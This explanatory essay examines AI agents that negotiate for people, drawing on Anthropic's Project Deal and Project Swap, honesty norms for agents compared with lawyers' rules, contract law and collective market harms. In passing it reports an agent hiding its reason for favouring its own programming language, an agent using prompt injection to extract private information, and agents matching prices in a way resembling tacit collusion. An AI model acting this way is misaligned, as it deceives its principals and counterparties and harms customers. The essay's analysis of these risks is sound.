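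Anthropic ran four markets at the same time with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. The deals in the two mixed markets were simulated, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent.

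The last column of the table shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large:

| | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price as seller of the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price as buyer of the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

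The advantage of about $2.50 was 12–13% of the average price, $20.05. The average is a better comparison than the median price of $12, because a few expensive items raise both the average price and the average difference. The seller's and buyer's advantages add up, at least in Anthropic's statistical model, so an item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus.

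In one case, the same seller offered the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two markets. Opus sold it for $65 and Haiku for $38. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35. Opus had asked for $60 for the ruby and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Some of Opus's advantage therefore came from its higher opening price and from attracting more than one buyer.

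Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, the differences probably came from the models rather than the people. The price figures are slightly less certain than the number of deals, because the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding promising trades, these figures may overstate its effect on the price of a given item. Finding a better buyer would still have helped the person it represented.

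The experiment compared two agents, not an agent with a person. Someone with Haiku may have got less than a colleague with Opus but more than they would have got alone, especially if they would not have bothered to advertise a $12 item. Agents could make everyone better off and still widen the gap between people.

### Did people notice the difference?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with the Opus deals on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

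Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked everything their agents had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to rule out an effect, since a moderate preference for Opus could produce the same split.

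These participants also knew more than an ordinary customer would. Before they ranked the four markets, Anthropic had shown them the results of each, though not which models had produced those results. In a real market, someone whose agent sells a broken bike for $38 never learns that another agent would have got $65. The $38 doesn't look unfair, so asking people whether their deals were fair is a poor way to find out whether they are losing money.

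The 11 people who preferred Haiku's results weren't necessarily wrong, though. They ranked whole sets of purchases and sales, and someone could reasonably prefer the market where they got a book they really wanted, even if it cost $2 more.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't noticeably help, so it didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set their asking prices about $26 higher in the interview. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could easily be chance too.

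Prompts mattered much more in the negotiation competition, but its entrants all used the same model and worked hard on their instructions. In Project Deal, one participant simply told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic also mentions a conflicting result by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents did. If that holds more widely, people who give better instructions will get better deals even when everyone has the same model.

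### Agents that don't know what their principals want

One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A better negotiator might have paid less, but the snowboard would still have been the wrong purchase. In delegation-game terms, this was a failure of individual alignment.

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured how much agents know about the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to each other and traded on an open floor. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare this ranking with the agent's.

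An agent agreed with its principal on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short conversation, but agents this accurate can still make many bad swaps. Suppose an agent's mistakes were spread evenly over all pairs and each person was equally likely to prefer either book. When two agents both judged a swap to be an improvement, both would be right only 37% of the time. In 15% of these swaps, both people would end up with a book they liked less than their own. The real losses were probably smaller, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books that its principal likes about equally.

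According to Anthropic, the agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their principals. When the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model again mattered more than the instructions. But even a better negotiator needs to know which book its principal wants. For purchases that depend on personal taste, a longer interview with the principal may help more than a stronger model.

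This creates another kind of inequality. People who can explain clearly what they want, or who let their agent read years of messages and receipts, will probably be easier to represent. Someone who values privacy, or has trouble saying what they want, could use the best available model and still get a deal they don't want.

### How far do these results apply?

Everyone in both experiments was a volunteer from Anthropic, and every agent ran on Anthropic's models. The stakes were a few dollars or a second-hand book. One trader asked Claude to be nice because it would be dealing with coworkers, and Anthropic says it didn't make the first market especially competitive. A strong agent might press its advantage harder among strangers with more at stake, although people would presumably watch an agent more closely if it were buying them a car.

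The result seems to extend beyond Anthropic's models and staff. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) in which more capable assistants tended to negotiate better deals for their users. Some leading models also took a larger share of the gains than others in Bergemann and colleagues' tests.

But different models don't always get different results. When selling, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 and Terra each did about as well whether or not the buyer ran on the same model. Project Deal compared a developer's strongest model with its smallest, and two strong models may be much more evenly matched. There is fairly good evidence that a large gap in ability costs the weaker side money, but it's still unclear how much it costs in an important negotiation.

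### Having more agents, or faster ones

A better model is only one of the advantages a person can have. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) also covers whether people can use an agent at all and how many they can run. It includes speed, reliability and access to other software in an agent's quality. An agent that can search private databases and place orders may do more for the person it represents than a smarter one that can only give advice.

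Running more agents can change a price even if nobody negotiates better. In the castings case, the manufacturer's other supplier would charge $100,000, and splitting the gain equally sets the foundry's price at $98,000. Suppose the manufacturer sends out fifty agents and finds a supplier that would deliver in six weeks for $92,000. Its alternative is now worth $28,000 instead of $20,000, so an equal split of the remaining gain lowers the foundry's price to $94,000. The foundry gets $4,000 less, although its agent is as good as the manufacturer's. If it could afford a similar search, it might find a better alternative too.

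Small losses may also add up. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents could negotiate far more often than people do, which would give unequal agents more chances to produce unequal results. If the 12% price difference from Project Deal applied to $5,000 of purchases a year, a buyer with the weaker agent would pay about $600 more. Nobody has shown that this difference would apply to groceries or insurance, where sellers may not haggle.

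Other factors could make deals more equal. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that several weaker agents can outperform a stronger one, particularly if they use different models or tools, though each extra copy of the same agent helps less. Falling prices could let most people afford good models. Companies already have professional buyers and sales staff, while most consumers have nobody to negotiate for them. *Agentic Inequality* therefore accepts that agents could narrow existing gaps, for example by comparing prices or spotting deceptive offers for people who don't have the time. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users, but leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds of inequality.

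### Equal budgets and auctions

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest markets in which everyone's agent starts with the same budget of a virtual currency and bids for resources in auctions. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal means bidding until nobody would rather have someone else's purchases than their own, a condition called the *envy test*.

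*Virtual Agent Economies* describes two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One can give way in return for payment from the other. Suppose Ben could pay $500 for the flat and Ann, who is poorer, only $200. In an ordinary market, Ben gets it. If they bid with tokens instead, and each has 100, Ann might be willing to spend 60 because the flat matters more to her than her other requests, while Ben would spend only 40. Ann's agent could take the flat and pay Ben's agent 50 tokens, which it could then spend on something Ben wants more. The bids depend on how much each person wants the flat compared with other things, rather than on how rich they are.

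An auction can also make negotiating skill less important. If the highest bidder wins a single item and pays the second-highest bid, an agent can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to its principal, which a simple agent can do as well as a clever one.

But equal budgets don't make agents equally good at spending them. Everyone in Project Deal had the same $100, and people with Opus agents still got better prices. Even a simple bidding rule requires the agent to know what its principal wants, which was the main difficulty in Project Swap. When tokens have to last through many auctions, an agent must also judge which auctions to save them for, and a stronger model will probably make that judgment better.

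The envy test also has a practical weakness, because people can envy only what they know about. The seller of the $38 bike wouldn't normally see the $65 sale. An allocation could therefore pass the test because people are badly informed rather than well served.

Budgets also stay equal only if people can't buy more tokens. Tomašev and colleagues want some barrier between the agents' currency and ordinary money, but they accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. If people can exchange dollars for tokens, a rich person can buy back the advantage that equal budgets removed. The proposal therefore seems best suited to things that an institution can hand out by its own rules, such as computing time or places on a course, rather than goods from a business such as a foundry, which has no reason to accept tokens.

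### A minimum standard of representation

Another option is to guarantee everyone a competent agent, much as some courts provide a lawyer for defendants who can't afford one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists such baseline services among the remedies that supporters of agent markets have proposed, along with credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The paper says a solution probably won't come easily.

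A baseline is most useful for preventing simple mistakes. A public agency could require that an agent never accept a deal that is a loss by its principal's own figures, check prices elsewhere before it buys, and ask its principal before a large purchase. An agent can meet these requirements however good the other side is, but whether it haggles well enough depends on its opponent. An agent that meets this year's standard may face a much stronger opponent next year, so whoever runs the service would have to keep raising the standard and paying for better models.

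Matching agents by ability would protect weak agents from strong ones, but it would also keep them from some of the best trades. If Haiku agents in Project Deal had been allowed to deal only with each other, the people they represented would have had fewer goods to choose from and fewer possible buyers. Matching would help even less when a customer faces a large company, since the company is unlikely to use a weak agent. It would have to weaken its own agent to match the customer's, and someone would have to check that it did.

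Both remedies also require a reliable test of ability. Sourbut and colleagues found agents' capabilities much harder to estimate from data than their alignment. An observer who sees what the agents did can't tell what they could have achieved, or infer from their joint results how well each would have done alone. A credential based only on the model's name wouldn't reflect differences in tools, instructions and information.

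### Telling people how their agent compares

People in Project Deal mostly didn't notice their disadvantage, so telling them might help. A platform could warn a seller before the talks that the other side has a stronger agent, and the seller could then ask for a fixed price or approve the deal personally. The platform could also run the same market again with different models, roughly as Anthropic did, and then tell a customer that a better agent would have got about $27 more for the bike.

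A platform that runs both agents could easily make such a comparison, but the simulation needs the other side's price limit, and the result could reveal it. A single run can also be misleading, since the same agent may get different prices by luck. And the platform may earn more from its expensive models, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what customers lose by using a cheaper one.

Disclosure could also push both sides to keep buying better agents. In Project Deal, a seller who switched from Haiku to Opus gained $2.68, and a buyer who did so saved $2.45. If both switched, the price would rise by only 23 cents, but both would pay for the more expensive model. Each would still have a reason to upgrade, because staying with Haiku while the other side had Opus would be worse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, at least on price. Better agents might also find trades that weaker ones miss, and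 those gains wouldn't cancel out. But telling people only that the other side has a better agent encourages them to pay for an advantage that disappears once everyone has it, and doesn't help those who can't afford to upgrade.

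## What does a negotiating agent owe the other side?

People with weak agents would lose less if stronger agents had to deal fairly with them, but each agent works for its own principal. In the castings case, the manufacturer would gain from a three-week delivery at any price below $112,000. Its agent has this figure and would betray the manufacturer by revealing it to the foundry. The agent might get a better price by inventing a cheaper offer from another supplier, but that would cheat the foundry. Someone has to decide what the agent may hide, what it may exaggerate and when it has to tell the truth.

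### What lawyers may say for a client

Lawyers face the same conflict. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side, and confidentiality rules usually bar the lawyer from revealing what the client would accept.

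The official comment on Rule 4.1 allows some bluffing. By convention, negotiators don't treat a party's estimate of value, or what it says it will accept, as a statement of material fact. The manufacturer's lawyer could therefore say that the company won't pay more than $95,000 even though it would, but couldn't claim that another supplier had offered $92,000 if none had. The foundry expects some exaggeration about limits, but it may well rely on a specific claim about a rival offer.

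Anthropic sets a stricter standard for its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests". Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". They rule out even white lies, but Claude may decline to reveal something.

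| What the manufacturer's agent does | US lawyers' rules | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to reveal its limit of $112,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Says the company won't pay more than $95,000 | Usually allowed | Not allowed |
| Invents a rival offer of $92,000 | Forbidden | Not allowed |

The middle row is somewhat debatable, because Askell and Carlsmith's standard of truthfulness covers what Claude "sincerely asserts", and a bargaining position might not count as a sincere assertion. But the passage on negotiation makes no exception for bluffing.

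The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company warns that Claude may fall short. In the software contest described earlier, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a measure that would favour its own programming language and hid its reason. A lawyer can usually keep a client's motives private, but Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to pursue no hidden agendas, so the agent arguably broke this stricter standard.

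### Where the comparison with lawyers breaks down

A lawyer can't normally represent both the manufacturer and the foundry while they negotiate a price, and the ban usually extends to the lawyer's whole firm. No such rule applies to AI developers, so both companies can rent the same model, and its developer may then hold records of both sides' secrets.

The comparison fits even worse when one system proposes a contract for both companies. The system can't be considerate to the other side "without representing their interests", because it works for both. A neutral mediator, who represents neither party, is a closer comparison.

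The other side's protection can also depend on whether they negotiate directly or through their own agent. *Claude's Constitution* uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to cover Anthropic, the businesses that build services on Claude, and the users of those services. Suppose a shop has Claude negotiate refunds. A customer who types into the shop's chat window is presumably a user, and therefore a principal. Claude shouldn't manipulate her against her own interests, for example by inventing a deadline, even if the shop wants it to. If she sends her own agent instead, the shop's Claude would more likely treat that agent as an outsider. It would still owe the agent honesty, but the customer might lose some of the protection she would have had as a user.

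Finally, a lawyer who lies can lose their licence. Nobody can discipline a model this way, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it or the person who used it.

### The norms Anthropic is considering

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had consulted law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. Colliander's Swedish account of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), attributes this claim to unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), the company is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

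It is unclear how often an agent should check back with its user. A lawyer has to let the client decide whether to settle. But if NEC's agent had asked about each of its 1,300 parts, it would have saved the purchasing staff much less time. Anthropic also counts needless check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying. Still, a single question would have stopped the manufacturer's agent from turning down three weeks at $93,000. An agent should probably ask when its instructions don't mention a term that might be valuable, or when it is about to give up something its user asked for.

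Anthropic is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Its constitution already covers part of this. It tells Claude to treat instructions from another side's agent as information, not as commands, and allows it to be suspicious of an agent that shows ill intent. Treating instructions this way helps against *prompt injection*, in which one agent puts instructions in a message to make another misbehave. An agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used this technique to try to extract private information. Factual claims are harder to deal with, because ignoring a true one can keep the two sides from reaching a deal.

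The third idea is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. In Project Deal, Anthropic already turned each participant's interview into written instructions for their agent. A signature would make it easier to prove that an agent had gone beyond its task.

Payment authorisation wouldn't prove that the agent had decided well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the infrastructure for transactions between agents, points out that it protects the agreed terms but not the process that led to them. A persuasive product listing can change an agent's choice before anyone signs. If the foundry's agent talked the manufacturer's agent into paying $111,000, the contract would still be within the manufacturer's limit and every signature would be valid.

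### Whom does an agent's deal bind?

When a human buyer signs a contract within the authority an employer has given, the contract binds the employer, and it can do so even if the buyer broke a private instruction. Suppose the manufacturer privately told its buyer to pay no more than $95,000, and the buyer signed at $98,000. If the manufacturer had led the foundry to believe that the buyer could agree to such a price, the foundry could probably enforce the contract. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*.

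Software doesn't fit this doctrine neatly, because US agency law treats a program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. Still, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted. A federal law from 2000 also protects such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A user therefore can't get out of a deal just because a program made it.

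Mistakes are harder to deal with. The 1999 act lets a person undo some errors they make while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. It doesn't give the same right to someone whose own agent made the error. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and upheld the trades. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but someone who writes a prompt for a language model knows much less about the offers it will make.

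The United Nations' trade law commission addressed such surprises in a 2024 model law on automated contracting. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. A foundry whose agent sold castings for $1 by mistake could use this rule, but only in a country that has enacted the model law.

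A business may also have to pay for false information its software gives a customer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the airline wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf didn't exist yet, according to 凤凰网. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* made the same point to legal readers. The claim is too broad as a description of contract law, but more accurate about how agents may behave. None of the laws above covers whether an agent may bluff about its limit, or when it has to consult its user. General laws against fraud still apply to the people behind the agents. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people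 know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but that rule doesn't protect other agents.

Even a clear legal right may be hard to use. A newsletter on legal technology, *The Agentic Shift*, reports the argument that card companies' procedures for disputed payments don't suit purchases by agents. The procedures rely on evidence such as the buyer's location and browser data, which may not exist when the buyer is a program, and they have no category for an agent that misunderstood its user.

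### What honesty costs and what lying costs

The main argument against strict duties is that they handicap honest agents. An agent that is not allowed to bluff may face an opponent that is. The honest agent can also reveal information by staying silent. Suppose the foundry asks whether the manufacturer would pay more than $98,000. If the manufacturer's agent says "no" whenever that is true and declines to answer otherwise, the foundry can take its silence as a "yes". To avoid this, the agent has to decline every question of this kind, even when the true answer would help its principal.

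Project Swap gives some idea of how much people lose when their agents consider others. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to look after the other participants as well as their own principals. As Colliander reports, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. Some of the cooperative agents accepted books that their own principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one. That goes beyond fair dealing, and a principal who hadn't agreed to it would have reason to complain. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of lying, because an agent can be ruthless and still tell the truth.

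Weak duties have a cost too, and an example shows how it can suddenly grow. Suppose the manufacturer's agent says that another supplier has offered a six-week delivery for $84,000. If this is true, the manufacturer's alternative is worth $36,000, and it will pay the foundry at most $96,000 for three weeks. If it is false, the alternative is worth only $20,000, and the manufacturer would accept $98,000. The foundry can't check the claim and has to choose between two final offers:

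| Foundry's offer | Foundry's gain if the claim is true | Foundry's gain if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $98,000 | No deal | $14,000 |

The foundry does best to believe the claim as long as fewer than three in seven such claims (about 43%) are false, and each liar then saves $8,000. If more are false, the foundry insists on $98,000. Liars then pay what they would have paid if they had told the truth, while honest manufacturers lose the deal and the $12,000 they and the foundry could have shared.

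This makes it risky to let each user decide whether their agent is honest. A company that needs one batch of castings gains $8,000 from the lie and bears almost none of the damage to trust. The developer bears more of it, because its model negotiates for many companies. Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude as being in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems justified in one case can damage trust in everything it does later.

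A strict standard could even help the manufacturer, because a foundry that knows the manufacturer's model doesn't invent offers can believe a claim it would otherwise ignore. This works only if the foundry can verify which model it faces and the model is honest. The manufacturer could also lie to its own agent, which would then unknowingly repeat the false offer. Proof of the underlying data, through the attestation methods described earlier, would prevent this.

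### Should developers, platforms or governments set the rules?

A developer can change how every copy of its model behaves. But its rules don't bind its competitors, so a company that wants an agent that bluffs can rent one from another developer. A developer that earns money by satisfying users also has less reason to protect the people those users bargain with, apart from its interest in being trusted.

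A platform that hosts negotiations can impose the same rules on every agent, whoever built it. It can keep records, require agents to identify themselves, and suspend those that invent offers. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that safety will depend on the environment the agents share, so making models behave well one at a time isn't enough.

Older research on markets supports the idea that environment matters. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random but couldn't trade at a loss. They captured nearly as much of the possible gain as human traders. Aldridge adds that the result may not carry over to AI agents, because agents built on the same model may all make the same mistakes, which random traders don't.

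A good rule can also remove the reason to be ruthless. In a book swap, the platform could use *top trading cycles*, a procedure for people who each own one item:

1. Each agent points to the owner of the book its principal likes best. It may point to its own principal.
2. This always produces at least one closed loop, such as Ann pointing to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla to Ann. Everyone in a loop gets the book they pointed to and leaves.
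3. The remaining agents repeat the process with the remaining books.

Nobody ends up with a book they like less than their own, the result is on the Pareto frontier, and no agent can gain by misreporting its principal's preferences.

Aldridge's survey finds that current standards for agent commerce cover how agents reach tools and data, pay, and prove their identity and record. It finds no standard that sets a rule for who gets something when many agents want it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes a similar gap in A2A, a standard for communication between agents. A2A lets agents for competing principals deal with each other, but without the guarantees that mechanism design could offer.

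Aldridge proposes a method in which agents report only how much their users care about a few features, such as battery life, and a program matches users with products. In 100 simulated markets, the share of shoppers who did worse than they could expect from a random draw fell from 50% to 16% under this method. But it can't satisfy everyone when all shoppers want the same products, and one shopper in a test could have gained by misreporting their preferences. So even a careful allocation rule may depend on agents reporting honestly.

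Platforms and the businesses that agents deal with also have their own interests. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, asks whether a business must deal fairly with a customer who sends an agent. A car dealer could withhold prices from such agents or refuse to negotiate with them, which would take away most of the customer's advantage. Kern's article centres on an interview with the head of a company that sells automated negotiation to car buyers, so it favours access. A dealer might have good reasons to limit access, for instance if agents flooded its staff with requests. But if each business can decide alone, some will shut out the agents that bargain well.

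Only public authorities can impose duties on developers, platforms and businesses together, and enforce them against a company that refuses. But they are slower, and a detailed rule about prompts or models could be out of date within a year. A law might work better if it stated the duty, such as not inventing rival offers, and left platforms to work out how to check it. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers cite US stockbrokers' duty to seek the best available price, and the exams that brokers and advisers must pass. They suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. These measures would mainly protect the agent's own client, so a certificate would also have to cover honesty towards the other side.

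### Who can correct an outcome that nobody chose?

These duties all concern how a single agent behaves. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that many agents together will cause some harm even if none of them breaks a rule. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who called a representative the "actor" and the person represented the "author" of the representative's deals. If the manufacturer authorises its agent to buy castings, the manufacturer is the author of the contract. But when thousands of agents trade, they also settle on going prices and standard terms, which have no author.

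Inspecting individual agents may not be enough. Baronchelli and his colleagues had groups of language models play a game in which each agent earned a reward for choosing the same name as its partner. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even though none of its agents had shown that preference alone.

In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers matched prices even without exchanging messages. Competition law in the US and Europe bans agreements to fix prices, but firms that follow each other's prices without an agreement generally don't break it. A customer who overpays in such a market may have nobody to sue. The sellers can say their agents only responded to public information, and the developer can say it never trained the model to collude.

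Baronchelli's test is whether the person harmed can reach someone with the authority to put the outcome right. Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to settle every dispute. Baronchelli thinks a few platforms are more likely to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers dividing power among separate institutions, as markets do. In the pricing game, for example, the platform could change how it displays prices, a regulator could examine every seller's records, and a court could order compensation.

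This division also prevents a platform from being the only judge of rules it profits from. But each institution needs enough power to act, and the regulator would need access to data that the platform may want to keep secret. An outcome produced by agents on several platforms in different countries would be even harder to correct, because no single regulator could order all the platforms to change.
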